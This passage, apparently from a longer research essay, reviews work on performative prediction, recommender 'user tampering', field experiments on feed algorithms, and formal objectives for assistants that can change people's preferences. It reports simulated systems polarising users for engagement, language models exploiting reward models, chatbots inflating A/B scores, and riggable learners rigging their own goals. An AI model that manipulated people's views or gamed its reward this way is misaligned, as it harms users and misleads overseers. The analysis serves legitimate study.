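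The site can do better than the stable point, where its average squared error is 0.1875. If it predicted click rates of 83.3% for regular readers and 16.7% for occasional ones, they would click about 76.7% and 23.3% of the time. Those predictions are too extreme, but the error still falls to about 0.183 because clicks are easier to predict when the odds are more lopsided. This is the performatively optimal point, where "optimal" refers only to the site's error. Regular readers would have clicked 70% of the time without the site's influence, and the optimal model moves them further from that baseline than the stable one does.

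Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, separate two sources of such a gain: "learning", which means fitting people as they currently are, and "steering", which means moving people to where the error is smaller. In the news example, switching from the stable model to the optimal one would raise the error by about 0.007 if readers went on clicking as before. The change in readers' behaviour lowers it by about 0.011, so the error falls overall. Steering in this sense needn't be deliberate either.

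According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), developers would usually prefer the optimal point but often aim for a stable one because it is easier to find. A stable point is also easier to verify, because a developer can check stability with data from the current model, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Missing the optimum may be better for collective reflection if the optimum involves more steering.

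Stability also has a risk. An assistant's picture of a community's values could match the community's recorded views perfectly because the assistant helped form those views. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. Asking existing users may not reveal the problem. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model's results among its users carry over to everyone else. In the worst case they consider, users do what the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. Similarly, members of an assembly might come to agree with their assistant's forecast of public opinion while other residents move away from it.

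Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Without those conditions, it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the best setting is 1/2 but retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Sudden responses like those in this example are common where people act only once a prediction passes some threshold.

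### When the influence is strong

An assistant that people consult about their deepest values might influence them strongly, so guarantees that assume people respond only weakly to the model may not apply. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers some reassurance. He assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model can't affect, which he calls a stable signal. In his example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch, and the stable signal might be a video's quality.

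Suppose a video would earn one minute of viewing on quality alone, and the platform's promotion adds two minutes for each minute it predicts. Starting from zero, plain retraining predicts 1 minute, then 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions. If the penalty divides each new prediction by three, the predictions approach 1 minute from any starting point. Predictions for a video half as good approach 0.5, so the ranking follows quality even though promotion affects viewing more than quality does.

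That result depends on influence being equally strong for every video. Hardt also covers uneven influence, where retraining can still settle, but the answer may no longer follow quality. If promotion did nothing for the better video and affected the worse one as before, the same penalty would leave the better video at 0.33 and the worse one at 0.5. Similarly, if one side of a moral question were much easier for an assistant to promote, retraining might settle on that side.

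There may also be no stable signal to find, as in Ruth's case. On the open account of reflection, this could be true of many important questions.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model a system whose users pick their favourites from its output. The system retrains on those picks, and users' preferences then shift towards what it now produces. If the system trains only on the picks, any kind of output with a large enough head start takes over, which they call "winner lock-in". In one experiment with an image generator, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of its pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the simulated users began by preferring cats, cats took over instead. When 90% of the training data came from a fixed, evenly mixed collection of real photographs, the categories stayed close to even whichever preference the users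 began with.

In the aeroplane simulation, users wanted only aeroplanes from the outset, and their preferences moved just 1% of the way towards the system's output each round. Most of the takeover therefore came from repeatedly selecting for a taste they already had, so the result is weaker evidence about changing minds than it might seem. The preference drift was again an assumption, and no real people took part. The finding about outside data is more useful, but with enough outside data the result depends on what the collection contains, so whoever assembles it strongly influences where the system settles. For human values, the equivalent would be views from people whom no assistant had influenced, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's point about chatbot users suggests that such people may become hard to find.

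Ignoring the future was the safe behaviour in the unit tests, but *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a case where it does harm. When developers repeatedly retrain a reward model on a language model's answers, the language model influences how the reward model will score it later. Standard training ignores this influence. The language model exploits the reward model's mistakes, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce them. Adding a penalty on this influence prevented the failure in small simulations and improved the answers of a language model with about a billion parameters. But the paper assumes that what people truly want is fixed, so only the reward model can change. If people could change too, a system that took account of its effect on future ratings might also have an incentive to change the raters.

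Companies already use something like an outer loop when they run A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example to show how this can favour the worse chatbot. Two chatbots help people write emails, and both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. For difficult requests, the better one succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%. The better one's drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages people to come back with difficult requests. Over two rounds its success rate is 81.1%, against 86.65% for the weaker chatbot, whose users mostly stick to routine requests.

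These users have changed what they ask for, though their values may not have changed. A company that kept the chatbot with the higher score would still be keeping the worse one. Li points out that a chatbot could also raise its score by suggesting easy follow-up tasks, without getting better at any of them.

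## Have recommender systems changed what people want?

A chatbot that suggests easy follow-up tasks can raise its score within one conversation. Recommender systems serve the same people for years, so they could benefit from much slower changes in what those people want. Large platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, have begun to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks or likes. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, such a system may get the most engagement over time by moving users towards those tastes, even if it loses some clicks at first.

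*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why a taste might be easy to satisfy. The platform may have more content that suits it, or the taste may be strong, and someone who loves one kind of video engages more than someone who is lukewarm about everything. The paper adds that recommenders that consider only the next click can also move people in unwanted directions.

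### Losing clicks now to win more later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender that learned to sacrifice clicks in this way. The paper uses "user tampering" to mean manipulating users' opinions through recommendations to raise long-term engagement. A system *exploits* user tampering if the same training would have led it to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect what users later want.

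Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender offers each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Under a rule loosely modelled on field evidence about polarisation, users who see an article from the opposing side become more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender has data only on its own recommendations and the users' clicks.

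The trained recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it mostly showed them left-wing articles, which they had come to like more by then. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists mostly got what they had liked at the start. The same phases appeared with left- and right-leaning users whose exact tastes were not in its training data.

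This can increase total clicks if enough articles follow. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. Suppose it also raises his chance of clicking each later left-wing article by two percentage points (an invented figure). Over 20 such articles, that adds 0.4 clicks, for a net gain of 0.1. Over ten, it adds only 0.2, for a net loss of 0.1.

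In the simulation, tampering gained very little. A crude alternative, which recommended articles at random for the first ten and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Yet the learner ended up tampering each time the researchers retrained it. So a company can't assume that a system will leave people's opinions alone just because there is little to gain from changing them.

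On the other hand, Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose a simple learning method that provably converges on the best strategy. The neural-network methods that platforms use have no such guarantee and might never find that strategy. The researchers also wrote the polarisation rule themselves, much as Krueger and colleagues wrote the drift into their simulated news site. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), Sparr went further and rewarded simulated recommenders for manipulating users, to illustrate how an operator might one day steer opinion on purpose. He doesn't claim that any platform does so now.

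### Predicting and penalising the shift

One possible remedy is to score a recommender by how much users would have engaged if they had kept their initial preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who became interested in politics for her own reasons would then keep getting a feed based on her old interests. Carroll and colleagues try to allow for such natural changes in preferences.

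Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*, and each item as another list, *x*, of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives the item's value to her, *u · x*. Nobody can observe *u*, but the platform knows which items it offered her and which one she chose. The researchers assume that, among items equally common in her feed, she chooses each with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *β(u · x)*. A higher *β* means she picks her favourites more consistently.

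They then train a neural network on past choices. The network estimates a user's next preferences from her history, and the choice rule uses that estimate to predict what she will pick from the next set of items. As training improves the predictions, the network also learns how preferences tend to change, without being given a rule for it.

Before releasing a new recommender, a company could use the network to forecast how it would change users' choices over time. The new recommender selects a set of items for a user, the network predicts her choice, the company adds that choice to her history, and the cycle repeats. The company would run this simulation for thousands of users.

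The company then has to decide which shifts are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" they are prepared to trust and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define good change. One safe shift is no change. Another is the way a user's preferences would have moved if the system had picked items at random, which is a proxy for having no recommender. They would rather know how the user would change if she could see and take in everything available, but nobody has such data.

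Suppose Mia used to like gardening videos. After a month her feed is full of politics, and she values what she watches at 9. With her original preferences she would have valued the same videos at 3, and with the preferences she would have developed from a random feed, at 4. The penalised system adds the three numbers and gives the politics feed a score of 16. If it had kept showing her gardening, the numbers might have been 8, 8 and 7, for a score of 23. A system that counted only engagement would have chosen politics, which scores 9 to gardening's 8.

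Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever their feed makes convenient. They made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them. Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users into one narrow range of tastes and scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a short-horizon one. But judged by users' original preferences, its picks scored only −0.08, compared with 1.99. With the penalty, a long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to their original preferences, and its picks scored 6.21 by that measure.

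Engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, which put the penalised system below even the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would have good reason to refuse the penalty.

Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers used the trained network instead, both to train recommenders and to score them, the penalised system still came first. But the network's estimate of the unpenalised system's combined score was 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A company using such a model might correctly identify the safer system and still badly underestimate the harm from the other.

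The random feed isn't a neutral baseline either. In the simulation it shifted users' preferences in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders, and on a real platform it would reflect whatever people upload most. The penalty also discourages some harmless or welcome changes, which Carroll and colleagues accept for the sake of caution.

### Experiments on real feeds

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Since then, field experiments have measured some of the influence by changing people's feeds and then surveying them.

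The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues kept the algorithm but pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

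Two other teams studied X without the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension and a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They moved these posts down for some users and inserted more of them for others. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the platform's own algorithm by paying users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed during the summer of 2023.

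| Experiment | Users | Length of change | Engagement | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | Much less time on the platforms | No detectable effect |
| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 | 3 months | Less in total with like-minded posts | No measurable effect; 0.12 s.d. or more ruled out |
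| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | No significant effect | 2.1 points warmer to the other party, out of 100 |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | No significant effect | 2.5 points colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Up 0.14 s.d. | 0.12 s.d. more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant effect | No significant effect |

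User numbers include the comparison groups. A standard deviation (s.d.) measures how spread out people's answers are. A shift of 0.12 s.d. would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

Every experiment changed what people saw. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed, so removing an algorithm doesn't necessarily make a feed healthier. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

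Engagement didn't always change in proportion to exposure. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023) reports that users who lost the algorithmic feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. In the experiment that showed people fewer like-minded posts, they engaged less with such posts overall but with a larger share of the ones they saw.

Experiments on Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election hardly changed users' attitudes. The researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce hostility between the parties, but they detected no such effect, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* summarises a companion experiment in which removing most reshared posts for three months reduced people's knowledge of the news but not their polarisation.

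Experiments on X did find changes in attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues compare their effects on warmth to about three years of the long-term change in the United States. Their estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the group that saw fewer hostile posts. In the experiment on X's own algorithm, about 25% of those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

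When people switched the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, their views didn't move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. After the experiment, users who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than users who hadn't. This could help explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect at Meta. But the users who began on X's chronological feed had chosen it, and may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

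Because of this asymmetry, taking an assistant away doesn't necessarily show what people would have thought without it. If organisers removed it for an assembly's last weekend and nobody's view changed, they couldn't conclude that it had no influence, because it might already have affected which questions members asked and whom they trusted.

None of these experiments measured lasting values. Someone who comes to think an investigation is unfair has changed her opinion about an event, but may still want the same things from politics. The closest measure is party allegiance, which X's algorithm didn't detectably change in seven weeks. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. Some effects also fade quickly. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made people angrier and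 sadder while they scrolled, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference.

The experiments could also miss an effect that reaches all users at once. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and treated and untreated users alike will see them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's timeline, raises this possibility about the Meta results. Its participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets picked by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological timeline. The audit does not show whether such feelings last.

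### Did any of these systems learn to change people?

To show that a recommender exploits user tampering, researchers would have to compare it with one trained in a world where recommendations didn't change users. Field experiments instead compare people who have different feeds. They can show that a feed influences people, but that influence might be a by-product of promoting popular posts. On X, posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts may have done well because they were popular, because of choices the company made, or for some other reason that doesn't require the algorithm to have learned that users who become more conservative click more.

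The reranking experiment comes closest to testing whether a platform benefits from changing people's attitudes, and it found little sign of a benefit. Making people more hostile to the other party didn't significantly affect how often they visited X, how long they stayed or how often they liked and shared posts. People who saw extra hostile posts shared 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in the comparison group, but this difference could be due to chance. A larger study might still find a benefit to the platform, and a week is a short time for a change of attitude to affect someone's habits.

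Platforms could look for better evidence in their own records. The simulated recommender kept showing people articles they rarely clicked, then made up for the lost clicks once their tastes had changed. It would be strong evidence if a real system showed the same pattern and the pattern disappeared when training gave no credit for later clicks. None of the field experiments looked for this pattern.

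### From feeds to assemblies

An assistant in an assembly would share two features with these recommenders. It would get feedback through ratings or votes, and it would talk to the same people repeatedly, over several weekends or for years if it served a whole community. Organisers could also borrow from Carroll and colleagues by estimating how members' views would develop if they received briefings in random order, then investigating the assistant if it led them to different views. Scoring the assistant by members' initial preferences would be less suitable, since it would penalise the assistant for giving people information that changes their preferences, such as how battery hens live.

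Other features of feeds don't carry over to an assistant. A feed mostly selects what other people have written, and it gives no reasons that users could dispute. When an assistant argues openly, members of an assembly can check its facts and dispute its reasons. They also know that the assembly exists to examine their views, so they can be on their guard. On X, by contrast, 74% of the people in the reranking experiment noticed no effect on their experience. But arguing is a more direct way to change someone's mind than reordering posts, so the feed experiments may understate what an assistant could do.

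Recommenders also treat different users differently. The simulated recommender made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing. An assistant that gave everyone the same briefing would be more likely to push them all one way, as in Ruth's assembly. Outsiders could discover such a slant by asking the assistant the same questions, but members probably wouldn't notice it by comparing notes, because they would all have heard the same thing.

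## Whose preferences should count when the assistant can change them?

Organisers who noticed such a slant might try to train it out of the assistant, using a score that doesn't rise when the assistant changes people's views. Members' approval is the obvious score to try first, but a member who has changed her mind may rate the assistant differently than she would have at the outset, so the organisers have to decide which of her opinions counts.

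*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this decision, mostly for one person at a time. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, Alice may end up sincerely content, even though her earlier self would have been horrified.

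### A model in which the judge changes

Researchers usually describe a system like this with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their "dynamic-reward" model has five parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, *S*
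- a set of preferences the person can have, Θ
- a set of actions the system can take, *A*
- a rule, *T*, that gives the probability of each next state and next set of preferences, depending on the current ones and the action
- a reward function, *R*, for each set of preferences θ in Θ, which scores every possible step.

"Preferences" is shorthand for θ, which includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as beliefs and moods. Each θ also determines scores for steps at which the person would have different preferences. So Alice's preferences when she wants to be healthy can be used to rate what the assistant does for her later, when she wants fast food.

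A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no strategy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In the paper's example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob rates being shown the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. Conspiracy-theorist Bob rates them at 100 and −100. No strategy is best for both, because natural Bob would never want the content, even at times when he would enjoy it, and conspiracy-theorist Bob would always want it.

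Most readers will side with natural Bob, but the reason isn't in the numbers. Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana dislikes the nudges. Once she has energy, she wants them, even at times when she will be tired and dislike them. Here many people would side with the changed Diana, or at least hesitate. Any formula that uses only the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so it will probably get one of them wrong.

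### Eight objectives

Let *r*(θ, *t*) be the rating that someone with preferences θ would give to what happens at step *t*. The person starts with preferences θ₀, has θₜ at step *t*, and ends with θₙ. If the assistant had done nothing, she would have had θₜ′ at step *t*. Σ means the sum over all steps, and because outcomes are uncertain, the assistant maximises the expected value.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Appeal |
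|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*) | The person living through each moment judges it |
| Final | Σ *r*(θₙ, *t*) | People often judge better in hindsight |
| Initial | Σ *r*(θ₀, *t*) | Changing the person doesn't change the judge |
| Natural-shift | Σ *r*(θₜ′, *t*) | The judge can develop, as she would have without the assistant |
| Constrained | Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*), using only strategies that leave her preferences on the course they would have taken without the assistant | The assistant has no influence on preferences at all |
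| Myopic | *r*(θₜ, *t*) for the current step only | The assistant gets no credit for making someone easier to please later |
| Privileged | Σ *r*(θₚ, *t*), where θₚ is the set of preferences the designers consider correct | The best-placed judge decides |
| Unambiguously desirable | Σ *r*(θ, *t*) must be at least as high as under inaction for every θ she could reach. Among strategies that pass, the assistant picks one that no other improves on for some θ without doing worse for another | No version of the person would wish the assistant away |

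A recommender that collects clicks over time roughly maximises the real-time objective. Over three steps, always showing Bob conspiracy content scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so converting him gives the higher score only if the system plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing. If the person would give higher ratings on average after the change than they ever could before it, influencing them gives the higher total over a long enough period.

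Under the real-time objective, an assistant can score higher by influencing a person even when she would rather be left alone both before and after the influence. Suppose she rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and her influenced self would rate them at 25 and 20. Influencing her first and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving her alone both times scores 5 + 5 = 10. The objective adds the two selves' ratings as if they used the same scale. One could reply that her original self should have rated being influenced at −1,000 if she minded so much. But her influenced self could then raise her ratings too, and it's hard to see where they would stop.

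The final objective is worse for Bob, because it ignores his original opinion. Even if there is only one step, showing him the content makes him rate it at 100. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Judging by initial preferences can entrench them, although it seems safer. A therapy chatbot that serves Charlie's initial preferences may encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he endorses when he starts using it, even if he would soon have begun to doubt them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measure his preferences, the system's best strategy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring again later may not help, because by then Bob will sincerely ask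 for more of the same. An assembly that meets every year with the same assistant could have this problem too.

More surprisingly, an assistant that pursues the initial objective can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he will never try. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he hates it once he is a poet. The assistant uses Derek's initial preferences as its standard throughout, but those preferences are for a life that changes him.

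The natural-shift objective would help Charlie, because it counts the preferences he would have developed without the assistant, including his doubts about his habits. The recommender penalty described earlier works similarly, using a random feed to estimate how tastes would have developed. But this objective doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if he hadn't used the assistant. Using it also means giving up on helping people become wiser than they would have been anyway.

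The constrained objective would protect Derek, but in most of the paper's examples it leaves the assistant nothing to do. For instance, an assembly's assistant could hardly describe how battery hens live without changing someone's preferences about farming.

Looking only one step ahead also doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait pleases readers now but leaves them disillusioned with everything they read later. A myopic system serves it anyway, while a system that planned further ahead would account for the later fall in ratings and avoid it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. So lengthening the horizon removes one kind of influence and can introduce another. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender that chooses each video to maximise the length of the whole viewing session makes one choice at a time, but its score depends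 on everything that follows.

The privileged objective would let designers ignore all other preferences if they could identify the right ones. Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition as a version of this objective, along with attempts to correct for people's biases. The objective is open to the same disputes about what makes an idealised judge the right one, and the designers would still have Derek's problem if the correct judge wanted something that changes people.

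Under the last objective, which the researchers proposed themselves, the assistant may influence a person only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as having no assistant. This gives each version a veto, so nobody has to choose one as the judge. Inaction always passes because it is the same as having no assistant, but in Bob's case nothing else passes. Each time the system shows him the content, natural Bob's rating for that step falls from 10 to −100, so he vetoes any strategy that includes it. With the same numbers, the objective also rules out the trainer nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that this may be too cautious, and suggest that if no action passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

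The rule also gives a veto to every person the assistant could turn someone into, even if it never does. A more persuasive assistant can turn people into more kinds of person, including fanatics, so the rule becomes stricter as assistants become more capable. It could eventually rule out help that everyone alive would welcome.

All eight comparisons assume that researchers know people's possible preferences and how these change. Several also require knowing what would have happened without the assistant. None lets a person directly state a preference about how her preferences change, which Ashton and Franklin wanted recommender systems to ask about. Carroll and colleagues think the model could be extended to include such preferences, and that it would adapt easily to a group, with the group's combined preferences replacing one person's.

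### Scoring the assembly of one hundred

In the earlier assembly, X-holders approved of the assistant's work at a rate of 0.6 and Y-holders at 0.9, and the assistant moved 30 of the 60 X-holders to Y. Assume that approval depends only on the conclusion a member judges by. The score for the shift now varies with the objective:

| Objective | Assistant moves nobody | Assistant moves 30 |
|---|---|---|
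| Final | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Real-time, with the shift between two equal periods | 0.72 | 0.765 |
| Initial | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Natural-shift, if 10 members would have moved from X to Y unaided | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Myopic, with ratings collected before the shift | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Privileged, with X or Y as the correct view | 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.6 or 0.9 |
| Constrained | 0.72 | Not allowed |
| Unambiguously desirable | Allowed | Allowed, but no better |

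Only the final and real-time objectives reward the shift. The real-time reward is half as large because members spend half the time with their old views. If the assistant served the assembly for ten periods and shifted the 30 members' views after the first period, the real-time score would be 0.801, almost as high as the final score. So when an assistant stays with a community for years, the real-time objective rewards shifting views nearly as much as the final objective does.

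In the natural-shift row, the assistant is scored by the views members would have reached by the end without its help. If ten members would have switched sides unaided, each side would have 50 members, and the average would be 0.75 whatever the assistant did. The final objective would also start higher, so the assistant would gain 0.06 from the shift instead of 0.09.

When the two scores are equal, the assistant has no reason to move people or to avoid moving them, because the members in the example don't care whether it does. It would use the briefing that converted 30 people if that briefing were slightly clearer. Suppose the members do care, and that moving 30 of them lowers approval to 0.5 among people who hold X and raises it to 0.95 among people who hold Y. The shift now scores 0.68 by initial views, so the assistant does better by leaving members alone. It scores 0.815 by final views,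 slightly more than before.

The unambiguous-desirability rule now forbids the shift, because it looks worse from the standpoint of X than no shift. That would be a good result if the assistant had lied to the 30, but the rule would also forbid the shift if the assistant had told them something true and important about hens and the remaining X-holders just disliked losing allies.

### When can a learner rig what it learns?

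An assistant has to find out what people want while it is already working for them, and how it finds out may affect the answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, ask when a learner can take advantage of this.

One example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. Being a banker is worth 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor, because becoming a banker is easier. The child adopts the goal recommended by the first parent she asks. In general, a learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function *R* based on the learner's history *h*, which is everything it has done and observed.

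The process is *unriggable* if the learner's strategy doesn't affect what it should expect to conclude. More exactly, let *e*(*h*) be the probability-weighted average of the reward functions after history *h*. At any point, the expected final value of *e*(*h*) must be the same for every strategy the learner could follow from there. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. Ordinary investigation is unriggable. If a detective expects a fingerprint test to make a suspect look guiltier, she should already suspect him more.

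The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the learner's control settle the answer, and the learner only gathers evidence about those facts. If μ stands for a way the world might be, there must be some fixed link between μ and the right reward function such that

P(*R* given *h*) = Σ P(*R* given μ) × P(μ given *h*),

adding up over all the ways the world might be. The learner's actions can affect which evidence it sees, and so its estimate of μ, but not the link between μ and *R*.

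What the child believes about her parents determines which property she has:

- If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process is riggable. She chooses her goal by choosing whom to ask.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. Whomever she asks, she expects an even chance of each goal. But she can still influence it, because when the parents disagree her choice of parent decides the matter.
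- If she knows that her parents agree, but not on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible worlds is rich enough. A learner would have the same best strategy under either process. This offers only limited reassurance, because the counterpart may involve reward functions that nobody had in mind. In the example of the child with independent parents, one such function is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

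A chess example shows what can go wrong in a process that is unriggable but open to influence. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Whichever it chooses, there is still a one-half chance that the reward will be for a white win and a one-half chance that it will be for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent chooses to swap the rewards because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

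Riggable processes can be more wasteful. Suppose asking the mother costs the child 1 point whichever career the child wants, and the child knows what each parent will say. She still asks her mother, because changing the standard gets her 10 − 1 = 9, which is better than the 1 she would get as a doctor. Asking her father would have been better by either standard, since it avoids the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the best strategy does worse *for certain* by all of them than another strategy would, so an unriggable process never leads to such a loss.

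They also trained simulated agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The designers treated the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the riggable agent learned to go straight for the money without asking, because its rule treated the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asked. Its rule gave it 4.9 points. By the correct standard it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he stood closer. Its rule gave it 5.2 points, but by the correct standard it scored 2.45 on average, about half what it would have scored by going to the mother.

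Something similar to the first of these failures could happen in an assembly. An assistant that does well while members remain undecided might avoid raising the question that would settle their minds, and nobody could point to a false statement or a slanted briefing.

### Could reflection meet either condition?

Ruth's assembly on donated kidneys is riggable if the assistant chooses the order of the arguments, because whichever argument comes first wins over every member. If the organisers instead toss a coin to decide which argument each member hears first, and the assistant can't affect the members in any other way, the expected result is an even split whatever the assistant does. The process is then unriggable. It is even uninfluenceable, because the coins determine the result. But people wouldn't usually want a coin to settle their values. Both conditions prevent the assistant from choosing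 the answer, though they don't ensure that the answer is good.

A moral realist might hope to rely on moral facts, which the assistant couldn't change. But an assistant that learns from votes learns what members conclude, and it can influence that. On the idealising account, the relevant fact would be what members would want after some ideal process. For Ruth, this fact doesn't exist until somebody says which argument comes first in that process. If reflection creates its own answer, as on the open account, an assistant that takes part in reflection helps create the answer it is trying to learn.

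Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't affect that goal. If the goal will be put in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. But if the agent is told to pursue the goal that *would* have gone into the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, it again can't affect the goal. It can still write whatever it likes, but it learns nothing from doing so about what people would have written.

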